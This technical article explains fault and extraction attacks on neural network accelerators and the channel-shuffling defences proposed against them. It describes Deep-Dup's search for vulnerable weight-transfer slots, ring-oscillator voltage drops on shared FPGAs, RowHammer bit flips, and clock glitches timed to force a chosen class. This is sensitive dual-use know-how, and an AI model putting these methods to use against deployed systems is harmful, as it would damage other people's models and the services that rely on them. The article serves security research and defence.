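# Moving-target defences against weight extraction and fault attacks on neural network accelerators

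## How do weights reach an accelerator, and who could interfere with them?

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or a circuit configured on a chip, that runs neural networks quickly. Many accelerators keep a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in a separate memory and copy them onto the chip piece by piece each time the network runs. The copying usually follows the same order every time, so an attacker who learns the order can target a particular piece. Moving-target defences remove this predictability by changing the order or timing of the copying, or where the weights are stored, without changing the network's answers.

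There is little research on such defences for accelerators, and most of it is in two papers by the same four researchers. *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020), presented at a security conference in 2021, showed how to ruin a network by corrupting a small number of transfers. *DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues, 2024) proposed shuffling the transfers as a defence.

### The path of the weights

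A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Running a finished network on a new input, for instance to label a photograph, is called inference. In image networks most layers are convolutions, and the data travel through them as parallel channels: grids of numbers, each recording where some feature, such as an edge, appears in the picture. Output channel *o* of a convolution layer is

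$$y_o = \sum_i W_{o,i} * x_i$$

where $x_i$ is an input channel, $W_{o,i}$ is a small grid of weights, often three by three, and the star means sliding that grid across the channel and summing the products at each position. A layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and three-by-three grids has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights.

Designers often compress the weights with 8-bit quantisation, which replaces each one with a whole number from −128 to 127 and keeps a scale factor to convert back. Each weight then takes up one byte instead of the four needed for a 32-bit floating-point number.

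Even at one byte each, the weights of a large network may not fit on the chip. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 23 million weights according to Rakin and colleagues, or 23 megabytes. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. In *Neighbors From Hell*, Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020) used one of the largest FPGAs of the time and set aside 5,142 on-chip memory blocks, 44% of the total, for the part of the chip that held the neural network accelerator. At 20 kilobits a block, that is about 13 megabytes, and the accelerator needs some of it for inputs and intermediate results. Memory outside the FPGA's own circuitry is far more plentiful. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* lists 64 gibibytes of DDR4 memory for each FPGA that Amazon's cloud business currently rents out.

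The weights are stored in external memory, and the accelerator fetches them one layer at a time. In the arrangement that Rakin and colleagues describe, the on-chip buffer requests data from an external address, receives a signal that the data are ready, and reads them. Each clock cycle transfers one "package" of weight data, whose size depends on the width of the connection. Over a 128-bit connection, for example, a package would hold sixteen 8-bit weights, and ResNet-50 would need about 1.4 million packages. Once a layer's weights are in the buffer, the processing engine computes that layer, and then the next layer's weights replace them. This repeats until the network produces its output. By then the buffer no longer holds the first layer's weights, so the accelerator has to fetch all the layers again for the next image.

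The layers need the same weights whatever the input, so the order of the transfers can be settled before the network runs, and usually is. Luo and colleagues used an open-source accelerator called VTA. A compiler, Apache TVM, turns the network into a stream of instructions for VTA, some of which load weights from external memory into the chip's buffer. The compiler can look for a fast schedule in advance, and the accelerator then follows it for every input. Each position in the sequence of transfers, called a slot, therefore carries the same weights in every inference. An attacker who disturbs slot 1,000 and sees how the network's answers change can expect the same result from disturbing that slot again.

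VTA runs the first convolution layer and the last fully connected layer on an ordinary processor beside the FPGA circuitry, so their weights don't take this route. Luo and colleagues credit this for VTA resisting Deep-Dup better than a hand-built accelerator did. "Persistent" accelerators, which Boutros and colleagues describe as common among network-connected cloud FPGAs, keep all their weights on the chip. Corrupting transfers from external memory would not work against these, but the network must be small enough to fit on one chip or be spread over several.

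### Three attackers

The attacker in *Deep-Dup* corrupts weights in transit. She rents part of the FPGA that runs the victim's accelerator, loads her own circuits there, and uses them to disturb the chip when chosen packages of weights arrive. This causes a duplication fault, in which the receiver records one package twice and the copy replaces the package that should have followed. Rakin and colleagues assume that the cloud operator is honest, that the attacker can run her circuits at the same time as the victim's, and that she can tell whether weights or input data are being transferred at a given moment. They argue that she could tell the two apart using leaks such as electrical crosstalk between long wires on the chip. She doesn't alter the copy of the weights in external memory, so the next inference starts from correct weights and she has to repeat the attack.

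A different attacker changes chosen bits of the weights stored in memory. The damage from this bit-flip attack lasts until someone reloads the network. The attacker doesn't need an FPGA, but is usually assumed to be able to run a program on the victim's machine and get it placed in memory close to the victim's data. The program can then exploit RowHammer, a flaw in which repeatedly accessing some rows of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Luo and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who used this method to degrade a network running on an ordinary processor.

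Other attackers want to copy the weights, perhaps to avoid the cost of training a network, and they only need to read data, not corrupt it. Zhu and colleagues, as summarised by Luo and colleagues, recovered a whole model by monitoring the unencrypted packets on the bus between a computer and its graphics processor. Boutros and colleagues describe another attack that extracted information about an FPGA accelerator's layers and weights from its memory traffic. These attackers use either physical access, such as a probe on the board, or a side channel, meaning an unintended leak through timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. The order of the transfers matters to them because they must put the data they read into the right places in the model.

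Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. A white-box attacker knows its weights and structure, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs for inputs they choose. Rakin and colleagues' white-box attacker also has several batches of test data and the gradients, which measure how the network's error responds to a small change in each weight. Their search doesn't use the gradients, however. Their black-box attacker has the outputs and a sample test set. Luo and colleagues later described the same black-box attack as requiring no training or test data. The original definition is safer, since the attacker must feed the network some inputs to learn whether a fault did any harm. Both labels describe only knowledge of the network, and even the black-box attacker in *Deep-Dup* knows when weights are being transferred.

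### The power supply that tenants share

Corrupting weights in transit depends on a multi-tenant FPGA, where several customers' circuits share the chip. Sharing makes economic sense for a cloud operator because a single customer's design may leave much of a large FPGA idle. In the designs that Boutros and colleagues review, the operator installs a "shell" that handles memory and network connections, and each tenant programs a separate region of the chip. Some of these designs allow up to four tenants. One tenant's circuits need not be wired to another's.

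All of them still draw current from the same supply. A digital circuit works only if each signal arrives before the next tick of the clock, a condition that Boutros and colleagues write as

$$t_{clk} \geq t_{c2q} + t_{comb} + t_{setup} + t_{skew}$$

Here $t_{clk}$ is the time between clock ticks and $t_{comb}$ is the time a signal needs to pass through the slowest logic path. The remaining terms are small allowances for the sending register to release its value, the receiving register to settle, and the clock to reach different places at slightly different times. When the voltage falls, logic slows and $t_{comb}$ grows. If it grows enough to break the inequality, the receiving register stores a wrong value.

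A tenant can lower the voltage for everyone by drawing a lot of current. The drop equals the current multiplied by the impedance of the power network. A steady current causes a steady drop through the network's resistance, and a sudden change in current causes a further, brief drop through its inductance. Capacitors on the board and the chip cover short surges; Rakin and colleagues note that designers typically size them to cover a change in current for at least two clock cycles. An attacker therefore wants a large load that she can switch on and off abruptly. Ring oscillators work well for this. They are loops of logic whose output feeds back into their input, so they flip as fast as the chip allows.

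Physical separation gives limited protection against this. Boutros and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ring oscillators, which are loops of logic, caused errors in simple adder circuits 42 columns away on the same chip. Cloud operators can scan customers' designs for such loops, and AWS does. Boutros and colleagues ran their own tests on an Intel Stratix 10, with attacker and victim in separate regions that each had a little over two-fifths of the chip's logic. They also built two further attacking circuits that contained no loops and would pass a conventional scan. These circuits switched large blocks of logic on and off through clock gating, an ordinary power-saving technique.

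The circuits did cause timing errors, but an image-classifying accelerator's accuracy held up against even the strongest of them when it ran at its safe clock speed. This result seems to conflict with *Deep-Dup*, but the two attacks had different targets. Boutros and colleagues disturbed a running accelerator without relying on weight transfers, and neural networks tolerate scattered arithmetic errors fairly well. A wrong weight in the buffer affects every calculation that uses it, and Rakin and colleagues chose the weights that would do the most harm. Most likely, a shared power supply lets an attacker cause errors, and the damage depends heavily on where those errors occur.

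### Do public clouds share FPGAs between strangers?

When Rakin and colleagues presented the attack in 2021, they acknowledged that cloud providers did not yet let multiple users share an FPGA at the same time, but expected that this might change. Five years later, there is little sign of such sharing in the large providers' documentation.

In 2016, when AWS launched F1, its first FPGA service, it made the plainest statement that customers do not share FPGAs. In AWS's *Developer Preview*, Jeff Barr wrote that the FPGAs "are dedicated to the instance", meaning the virtual machine that a customer rents. AWS has published no equally direct sentence about the current generation, F2, but F2's terms are consistent with this. Customers rent one, two or eight whole FPGAs. According to AWS's developer guide, as it stood in June 2026, each FPGA has two partitions, one for Amazon's shell and one for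 custom logic that "the FPGA developer" creates, which leaves no place for a second customer. AWS is still expanding the service, and added Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada in November 2025 (AWS, 2025).

Microsoft rents between one and four FPGAs with each virtual machine in its Azure NP series and mentions no option to rent part of an FPGA. It stopped selling new reservations on April 2, 2026, will shut the machines down on May 31, 2027, and recommends graphics processors as replacements. Alibaba Cloud advertises FPGA virtualisation with "security isolation in the cloud", which could mean one tenant per chip or several.

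On this evidence, no large public cloud is known to let unrelated customers run circuits on the same FPGA at the same time. Only AWS has explicitly ruled it out, and it did so for hardware it has since replaced. Some research systems do support sharing. One of them, AmorphOS, ran on AWS's F1, so a customer who rents a whole FPGA could in principle divide it among its own users. Progress has been slow even in research, and Mainas (2025) still described support for FPGA virtualisation as often limited. For now, the attacker who corrupts weights in transit is confined to laboratory prototypes and possible private deployments.

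The other two attackers do not depend on this market. Cloud customers ordinarily share servers, though not FPGAs, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* presents a physical server reserved for one account as a special option. Someone who owns the machine or can open it up can attach a probe without being a cloud tenant.

### Where the term "moving-target defence" comes from

The term *moving-target defence* became common in US government work on computer security well before anyone applied it to neural networks. NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs' Report* (2009), from the federal programme that coordinates research on networking and information technology, argued that systems which stay the same for long periods favour attackers, who can study them at leisure and reuse whatever works. Its slogan for the alternative was "Attacks only work once if at all." Such a defence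 needs a space to move, which is a set of different configurations that all do the job, and a mechanism to move, which switches between them on a schedule or in response to events. The report listed address space layout randomisation, which places the parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses, among the technologies that made the idea practical. NIST's *moving target defense* entry, the current definition from the US standards agency, similarly describes controlled change that increases attackers' uncertainty, shortens their window of opportunity and increases the resources they need. In an accelerator, the space to move consists of all the transfer orders, timings and memory locations that yield the same answers, and the mechanism has to pick a new one before the attacker can use what he learned about the old one.

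## How does an attacker find the few weights that matter?

Most of a trained network's weights matter very little individually. When Rakin and colleagues placed 100 duplication faults at random in VGG-11, an image classifier, its accuracy fell only from 90.23% to 90.04%. When they chose the places, 77 faults cut it to 10.94%, which is about what guessing would achieve on the ten image classes of the CIFAR-10 test set. ResNet-20, a much smaller network, lost less than three percentage points to 180 random faults. Boutros and colleagues mention a likely reason for this tolerance, which is that in some studies designers could remove about 90% of a network's weights without reducing its accuracy.

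An attacker who can disturb only a few transfers must find the ones that matter, and testing them all would take too long. The accelerator that Rakin and colleagues built took 588 milliseconds to classify one image with ResNet-50. Testing each of the network's roughly 1.4 million transfer slots once, on a single image, would take nearly ten days. Testing every pair would take about 19,000 years.

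### What a duplication fault changes

The voltage drop that delays a package doesn't slow the clock, whose components have a separate supply, so the late package is still on the wires at the next tick. If the fault strikes package $D_k$, the buffer ends up with

$$\hat D_k = D_k, \qquad \hat D_{k+1} = D_k$$

and the later packages arrive normally. The attacker chooses $k$ but has no say over the new values, which are whatever the preceding package held. For small changes, the effect on the network's error would be roughly

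$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx g_{k+1} \cdot (D_k - D_{k+1})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the correct ones, and $g_{k+1}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the lost package. A fault does little if the two packages are similar or if the network is insensitive to the weights that went missing. This is only a guide, since replacing a whole package is not always a small change, but it suggests why most random faults are harmless.

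An attacker who flips stored bits has finer control. She can shift an 8-bit weight by half its range by flipping its most significant bit. This may be why the bit-flip attack that Rakin and colleagues used for comparison needed only 28 flips to reduce VGG-11's accuracy to 10.8%.

Duplication faults don't always succeed, and a black-box attacker can't inspect the buffer to check. Rakin and colleagues therefore measured the success rate in a separate hardware test. They transferred the weights of YOLOv2, a network that finds and labels objects in pictures, while another copy of YOLOv2 ran on the same chip. One type of power-drawing circuit caused the intended fault in 84.84% of attempts. A second type, which FPGA design tools accept more readily, did so in 58.91%. Too much disturbance crashes the chip, so the attacker has to keep the disturbances short and well separated, and the search considers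 only slots that are some distance apart.

### The search

An untargeted attack tries to make the network wrong about everything. Its goal is to find altered weights $\hat W$ that maximise the average loss over a batch of inputs $x$ with correct answers $t$:

$$\max_{\hat W} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x; \hat W), t)\big]$$

A targeted attack uses the same expression but only feeds in examples of one class, such as pictures of ostriches.

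Rakin and colleagues adapted differential evolution, a standard optimisation method that improves a population of guesses by recombining them. Each attack round adds one slot to the set under attack. The round starts with $z$ randomly chosen slots, where $z$ is the search size. The attacker runs the network with a fault in each slot and records the loss. She then takes the candidates one at a time and produces four variants of each by combining the positions of other candidates. One of the four recipes is

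$$p_{new} = p_a + \alpha\,(p_b - p_c)$$

where $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ are the positions of three candidates picked at random, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a random number in the same range. Two of the other recipes also use the position of the best candidate so far. If a new position falls outside the permitted range, the candidate keeps its old one. The attacker tests the four variants and retains whichever of the five, including the original, produces the highest loss. After $z$ such steps, the best slot in the population joins the attack set. If the network still works too well, another round begins.

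A white-box attacker can do all this on her own copy of the network, in a simulator that includes an estimate of how often faults fail. She describes each slot by two numbers, the layer and the position within it. A black-box attacker doesn't know where one layer ends and the next begins, so she uses a single number, the position in the whole stream of weight transfers. She has to run every trial on the victim's accelerator and work out the loss from its output scores. She doesn't need to account for failed faults separately, because a slot where the fault rarely succeeds will tend to score badly.

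To count positions in the stream, the attacker must know when the weights start and stop arriving. Rakin and colleagues built a voltage sensor on the attacker's part of the chip and found that its readings were much steadier while YOLOv2's weights were arriving than while the model was calculating.

The search requires many runs of the victim network, known as profiling inferences. In the black-box tests $z$ was 100. Scoring the 100 starting slots and then four variants of each would take about 500 trials a round, or about 13,000 for a 26-round attack on ResNet-50. At 588 milliseconds each, the trials would take a little over two hours if the attacker judges each one by a single image, and proportionately longer if she uses a batch. Generating the variants took only about 16 milliseconds, so the attack's duration depends mainly on the speed of the victim's accelerator.

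The search needs neither gradients nor the values of the weights, but it depends on the fixed order of the transfers. The attacker uses the score from each trial to choose which slots to try next, so a slot chosen in the first round must still hold the same weights in the last round and during the attack itself. The particular order matters much less. Rakin and colleagues found that shuffling the packages once, into a different fixed order, hardly affected the search, whereas reshuffling them before every transmission did affect it.

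### What the attack achieved

Rakin and colleagues' main results for untargeted attacks are below. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The measure for YOLOv2 is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many objects the network finds and how often its detections are correct.

| Network and test data | Attacker | Faults | Before | After |
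|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | White-box | 28 | 90.77% | 10.92% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | White-box | 77 | 90.38% | 10.94% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | White-box | 1 | 70.79% | 0.19% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | White-box | 106 | 69.35% | 0.18% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | White-box | 175 | 72.97% | 0.19% |
| YOLOv2, COCO, more reliable circuit | Black-box | 30 | 0.428 | 0.06 |
| YOLOv2, COCO, less reliable circuit | Black-box | 63 | 0.428 | 0.14 |

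The paper gives slightly different starting accuracies for VGG-11 here and in the comparison with random faults, but the difference is too small to matter.

Rakin and colleagues state that they measured all the black-box results on their FPGA. They do not say this about the white-box results, for which the search ran in the simulator. The comparison of random and chosen faults on VGG-11 may also come from simulation, because it uses the same 77 faults and has the same post-attack accuracy (the share of test inputs classified correctly while the faults are present) as the white-box result. The strongest evidence that the whole attack works on a chip is therefore the damage to YOLOv2 and a targeted black-box attack on ResNet-50.

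In that targeted attack, 26 faults made ResNet-50 misclassify every ostrich in the test. They also lowered its accuracy across all classes from 72.97% to 46.96%, so an operator who checked the network's performance would have had a good chance of noticing. Targeted attacks on YOLOv2 needed between 6 and 20 faults. Six reduced average precision for sandwiches from 0.4063 to 0.0125, and 20 reduced it for people from 0.6039 to 0.0507. The second result would be dangerous in a pedestrian detector, even if everything else still worked.

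The fault counts in the white-box rows are each the best of three attempts, and a typical attack probably needs more. In separate simulations, Rakin and colleagues varied the fault success rate and reported averages over three runs. With 80% of faults succeeding, bringing ResNet-20 down to 11% accuracy took an average of 76.6 rounds, not 28, and VGG-11 took 98.9. When only 40% succeeded, the averages rose to 95.3 and 195.3. Unreliable faults slow the attack but don't prevent it, because many different combinations of slots can ruin the same network and the search can always add another slot.

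The networks varied widely in how easily they broke. Rakin and colleagues attribute this mainly to size: ResNet-50 has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18 and took 175 faults to break, compared with 106 for ResNet-18. They describe compact networks, those with few weights for their task, as especially vulnerable. But size can't be the whole explanation, because MobileNetV2 has 2.1 million weights and failed after one fault, while ResNet-20 has only 0.27 million and withstood more than two dozen. The two networks had different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but their structure probably matters too. Many of MobileNetV2's layers compute each output channel from just one input channel, so no other inputs dilute the effect of a bad weight.

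A weight's position in the network also mattered. In ResNet-20, about 80% of the vulnerable weights the search found were in the first two layers and the last. An error in an early layer passes through all the later layers, and an error in the last layer directly affects the output.

### Attacks on the timing of calculations

Other attacks have exploited regular timing without touching the weight transfers. *DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with *Deep-Dup*, used voltage sensors on a shared FPGA to tell which layer was running, and timed its faults accordingly to disrupt multiplications. The damage was modest, and *Derailed* (Ordoñez and Yang, 2024) put the largest loss of accuracy in the *DeepStrike* experiments at 14%.

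Ordoñez and Yang made a much more precise attack on the DPU, an accelerator design that AMD supplies for its FPGAs. The last layer of a classifier computes one score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. The DPU computes these scores in order, up to 16 at a time. Ordoñez and Yang briefly disturbed the clock, rather than lowering the voltage, so that some signals arrived too late.

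They first had to find out when the last layer was running. They injected a disturbance at one moment in the inference, recorded the accuracy on 300 images, moved to a slightly later moment and repeated this until they had covered the whole inference. Accuracy fell furthest near the end, to 10% for ResNet-50, 15% for MobileNetV2 and 20% for InceptionV1, another image classifier. Then they examined that short window more closely with 30,000 images and recorded which classes the network favoured after each disturbance. The relation was linear:

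$$t = T_{start} + \frac{C}{N}\,(T_{end} - T_{start})$$

where $T_{start}$ and $T_{end}$ mark the beginning and end of the last layer, $N$ is the number of classes and $C$ is the position of the class that the attacker wants. For class 500 out of 1,000, she would strike halfway through.

Disturbing just ten clock cycles put 93% of all images in the chosen group of classes on ResNet-50, 92% on MobileNetV2 and 81% on InceptionV1. Ordoñez and Yang cite an earlier clock attack that misclassified 98% of images, but it had to disturb the clock for about 10% of the inference time, and its errors landed in no particular class. In the targeted attacks in *Deep-Dup*, Rakin and colleagues made the network misclassify ostriches, whereas Ordoñez and Yang could make it label almost any picture as, for example, an ostrich or one of a few neighbouring classes.

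The attacker had a good deal of help in the experiment, because her circuit could switch the accelerator's clock and received a signal from the accelerator at the start of every inference. A tenant on a shared chip would need other ways to cause errors and detect when an inference starts. Ordoñez and Yang suggest that a tenant could detect the start from power use and cause the same errors by disturbing the voltage, but they didn't test this.

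They found that errors in convolution layers often disappeared before reaching the output, because later steps set negative values to zero and discard much of the detail. This differs from *Deep-Dup*, where early layers were vulnerable, because a brief clock disturbance spoils only the calculations under way at that moment, whereas a wrong weight stays in the buffer.

In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) made an FPGA classifier give a wrong answer of their choice by disturbing the clock once, during the final operation that picks the highest score.

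Changing the order of weight transfers would not necessarily stop any of these attacks, since the accelerator could load the weights in a random order and still compute the classes in sequence. A defence has to vary the order the attacker relies on. Ordoñez and Yang (2024) did this in *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation* by permuting the calculations in the last layer.

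### When nobody aims

Two studies tested attacks that disturb the voltage without timing the disturbance. Boutros and colleagues attacked an accelerator that kept all its weights on the chip and ran MobileNet-V1, a predecessor of the network that failed after a single duplication fault. They classified 50,000 ImageNet pictures at each of several clock speeds, once with the attacking circuits off and once with them on.

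The accelerator's safe speed was 540 MHz. With no attack, it could run 27% to 31% faster than that before accuracy suffered, and under the strongest attack it could still run 18% faster. At higher clock speeds during an attack, its control logic failed and it couldn't finish processing the images, so an attacker had little room to degrade the answers unnoticed.

Part of this resistance comes from the design software's safety margin, which in simple test circuits allowed an average of 13% more time than the slowest path needed. The rest comes from the network, whose raw outputs changed measurably at some speeds while its accuracy stayed the same. The chip was new, and Boutros and colleagues expect the margin to shrink as its transistors age. A large bank of ring oscillators could also crash the whole board, which denies the victim service until a power cycle but doesn't corrupt any answers.

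*Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* (Gerber, 2025), a master's thesis at Utah State University, is closer to a test of *Deep-Dup* itself. Gerber used the same model of FPGA board as Rakin and colleagues and tried to cause timing errors in AMD's DPU while it ran two networks, one that reads handwritten digits and YOLOv3, a later version of the object detector Rakin and colleagues used. He switched his circuits on and off at regular intervals and did not try to find particular weights.

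Gerber never obtained a wrong answer. Either the outputs matched the normal ones bit for bit, or the entire system crashed and he had to cut the power. The weakest setting that caused crashes was only slightly stronger than one that had no effect. The outputs stayed correct even in the few seconds between the start of an attack and the crash it caused. Gerber traced the crashes to a shutdown of the main supply to the chip's logic. A protective feature of the voltage regulator had probably detected an abnormal level and triggered the shutdown, though he did not confirm this.

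Untargeted faults should do little harm to accuracy, so Gerber's thesis doesn't contradict the finding that chosen faults are far worse than random ones. The exact match between outputs is harder to reconcile with *Deep-Dup*. If Gerber's disturbances had duplicated packages at anything like the rates Rakin and colleagues measured, at least some outputs should have changed slightly. The two studies used different accelerators and patterns of disturbance, and Gerber's measurements were too slow to show how far the voltage fell during each disturbance. He may have missed a narrow range in which faults occur without a crash, or AMD's design may have had more timing margin. Either way, an attack that works on one accelerator may not work on another, even on the same board.

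### Transformers

*Deep-Dup* covered only image networks built from convolutions. Much of today's demand for accelerators comes from transformers, the type of network behind language models. Xu, Meschkov and colleagues describe a sharp rise since 2024 in demand for running large language models in the cloud, including on FPGAs, and consider voltage-induced faults a particularly serious threat there. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, treats voltage faults in the transformers that control robots as possible rather than demonstrated.

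Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, used physical faults to change the behaviour of small language models on embedded graphics processors. They found aiming difficult because when the chip handles a given weight depends on the length of the prompt and varies from run to run. Their faults often worked anyway, since they didn't need to hit an exact target. This irregular timing would be a greater obstacle to a search like the one in *Deep-Dup*, which has to return to the same few packages thousands of times.

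## How can the transfer order change without changing the network's answers?

The search in *Deep-Dup* depends on each slot carrying the same weights in every inference. A defender can break that pattern by changing the order of the weights. But an accelerator matches each weight with an input by the weight's position in the buffer, so a random order would pair the wrong numbers. The defender must either tell the accelerator how to restore the original order or find other orders that give the same answers without being restored. In DeepShuffle, Luo and colleagues took the second approach by rearranging the network's channels.

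### Why channels can change places

With a bias term added, the earlier formula for output channel $o$ of a convolution layer becomes

$$y_o = b_o + \sum_i W_{o,i} * x_i$$

where $b_o$ is the bias, a constant that the layer adds to the whole channel. The formula for one output channel doesn't involve any other output channel, so the layer can compute them in any order. The input channels enter only through a sum, so their order doesn't matter either, provided that each $x_i$ still meets its own weights $W_{o,i}$.

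Suppose that a permutation $\pi$ lists the new order of the output channels, so that position $k$ now holds the old channel $\pi(k)$. The network then applies an activation function $\phi$, a simple operation such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer has weights $V$ and biases $c$. If the defender puts its input channels in the same new order, it computes

$$z_m = c_m + \sum_k V_{m,\pi(k)} * \phi(y_{\pi(k)}) = c_m + \sum_o V_{m,o} * \phi(y_o)$$

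The two sums contain the same terms, because $k$ picks out each old channel exactly once. The second layer's outputs stay in place even though the first layer's have moved. This works because $\phi$ acts on each channel separately and in the same way.

Luo and colleagues call the change to the first layer active channel shuffling and the matching change to the next layer passive channel shuffling. A layer in the middle of a network usually undergoes both. Its inputs follow the previous layer's permutation, and its outputs get a new permutation that the next layer must follow.

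A small example network has two inputs, three hidden units in place of channels, and one output. The hidden units have the weights a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1). For the input (1, 2), their weighted sums are 1 for a, 2 for b and 3 for c, which ReLU leaves unchanged because none is negative. The output weights are 2 for a, −1 for b and 1 for c.

| Order in the first layer | Order in the second layer | Calculation | Output |
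|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, b, c | 2×1 − 1×2 + 1×3 | 3 |
| c, a, b | c, a, b | 1×3 + 2×1 − 1×2 | 3 |
| c, a, b | a, b, c | 2×3 − 1×1 + 1×2 | 7 |

The last row has the wrong answer because the second layer still treats the first value as a's, although it is now c's. If each hidden unit's weights were sent as one package, the first slot would carry (1, 0) in the original order and (1, 1) in the new one. An attacker who targeted that slot in both cases would damage different units.

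VTA, the accelerator in the DeepShuffle experiments, stores weights and inputs as 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers in a different order gives exactly the same total. On hardware that uses floating-point numbers, rounding can make the last digits depend on the order, so the shuffled network's outputs may differ very slightly from the originals.

### Rules for a whole network

Real networks are more complicated than a chain of convolutions, and leaving a single part in the old order can make the answer wrong, as in the last row of the table. Luo and colleagues therefore give rules for the common building blocks.

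Batch normalisation is a step that rescales each channel using its own four numbers:

$$y'_o = \gamma_o \, \frac{y_o - \mu_o}{\sqrt{\sigma_o^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_o$$

The mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$ are estimated during training, and the scale $\gamma_o$ and shift $\beta_o$ are learned. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. When a channel moves, these four numbers must move with it, along with any others specific to the channel, such as a separate scale factor for quantised weights. Activation functions and pooling, which shrinks a channel by summarising small patches of it, have no trained numbers and need no adjustment.

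Residual additions impose a stronger condition. In a ResNet, shortcuts carry a block's input around the block and add it to the block's output. The addition works position by position, so the input and output must be in the same order. Adding (1, 2, 3) to (10, 20, 30) gives (11, 22, 33), but if the second list is reordered to (30, 10, 20), the sum is (31, 12, 23), which isn't a reordering of the right answer. The layer that feeds the block and the last layer inside it must therefore use the same permutation for their outputs, and the first layer inside the block must use it for its inputs.

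Some shortcuts contain a convolution, usually because the block changes the size of the feature map. The defender can then choose a new permutation for the block's output. The shortcut's convolution takes its inputs in the old order and produces its outputs in the new order, which the block's last layer must also use.

DenseNets, another family of image networks, place the channels from two layers side by side instead of adding them. Each layer can keep its own permutation, but the second needs an offset. Suppose two layers have three channels each and use the orders [3, 1, 2] and [2, 3, 1]. In the combined list, the second layer's channels are numbered 4 to 6, so its order becomes [5, 6, 4]. The next layer must read its inputs in the order [3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 4].

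The network's input channels and final outputs keep their order. Shuffling the input channels would mean rearranging every picture before the network could use it, for little benefit, because a colour picture normally has three channels and so only six possible orders. The final outputs stand for the classes, so shuffling them would require a new list of labels each time. The first layer's outputs and the last layer's inputs can still be shuffled. In the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, the first layer has 64 output channels and the last layer has 512 inputs.

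These rules don't cover every case explicitly. One exception is MobileNetV2's layers with a single input channel for each output channel:

$$y_o = b_o + W_o * x_o$$

Such a layer must keep its outputs in the same order as its inputs, and its weights must be reordered to match, so the layers on either side of it are tied to one permutation. If a fully connected layer follows a convolution and the network flattens each two-dimensional channel into a row of separate inputs, each row must move as a unit.

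Luo and colleagues count 14 permutations for ResNet-18 and give the total number of possibilities as

$$2 \times 64! + 4 \times 128! + 4 \times 256! + 4 \times 512!$$

This count seems wrong in two ways. First, the choices are separate, so their numbers should be multiplied, not added. Second, the residual rule appears to allow at most 12 separate permutations in a standard ResNet-18, three for each of its four widths. Each width has two blocks, and the defender can choose one order for the inside of each block, but the outputs connected by residual additions must all share a third. Neither point makes much practical difference, since a single layer with 64 channels has about $10^{89}$ possible orders.

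According to Luo and colleagues, a layer is suitable for shuffling if it contains trained numbers and has several channels that all undergo the same operation. They argue that the method therefore extends to fully connected layers and to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own results back in. In a recurrent network, the fed-back values would need to leave and re-enter the layer in the same order, much as the two inputs to a residual addition must be in the same order.

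### How DeepShuffle changes the order

DeepShuffle leaves the weights where they are in external memory and changes the order in which the loading program reads them. Rewriting all the weights in a new order for every picture would require a great deal of copying.

On VTA, that program finds the weights through pointers, which are stored memory addresses. The weights form a four-dimensional array: input channel, output channel, and the height and width of each small grid. DeepShuffle looks up the number of input and output channels in each layer, generates random permutations that satisfy the rules, and reorders the pointers along the two channel dimensions. The program then follows the reordered pointers and sends the weights to the chip. In the main tests, Luo and colleagues repeated these steps for every inference.

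The accelerator needs no modification, because it still receives an ordinary set of weights for an ordinary layer. The intermediate results come out in an order that matches the next set of weights. They never have to be put back in their original order, because the last layer takes shuffled inputs and produces class scores in the usual order. Generating the pointer orders takes most of the extra time, which totalled under 3% of inference time for the ResNets that Luo and colleagues measured.

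Luo and colleagues illustrate the process with the second convolution layer of ResNet-18, which has 64 input and 64 output channels. Suppose the weights for input channel $i$ normally arrive in a certain interval, and an attacker has learned to strike then. If DeepShuffle swaps channels $i$ and $j$, the weights for channel $j$ arrive in that interval instead. Channel $j$ may contain little information for the input picture, and then the same fault does little harm.

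VTA's processing engine handles 16 input channels and 16 output channels at a time. The count of 64! orders for a 64-channel layer assumes that channels move individually, so a group of 16 can contain channels from anywhere in the original layer. The loading program would then have to gather small pieces of data from scattered addresses. Moving whole groups of 16 would be simpler, but a 64-channel layer has only four such groups, which allow just 24 orders.

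Channel shuffling also leaves part of the order fixed. The layers still arrive one after another, so the first layer's part of the stream always carries first-layer weights. Each weight also keeps its place within its three-by-three grid. A weight in a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels can therefore turn up only in one of that layer's 64 × 64 = 4,096 grids.

DeepShuffle also leaves the data in external memory at the same addresses. If an attacker flips bits in a stored weight, DeepShuffle's pointers still lead the accelerator to the corrupted weight, wherever its channel now comes in the sequence. *HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle of reordering channels to bit-flip attacks. It shares two of its four authors with DeepShuffle and uses the same rules for batch normalisation and residual additions. For each pair of neighbouring layers, its algorithm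 draws a random sequence of channel numbers. In that order, it copies each output channel of the first layer, and the matching input channel of the second, into the next free position of a new array. This moves the weights to different addresses, so the attacker has to find them again.

### Shuffling packages instead of channels

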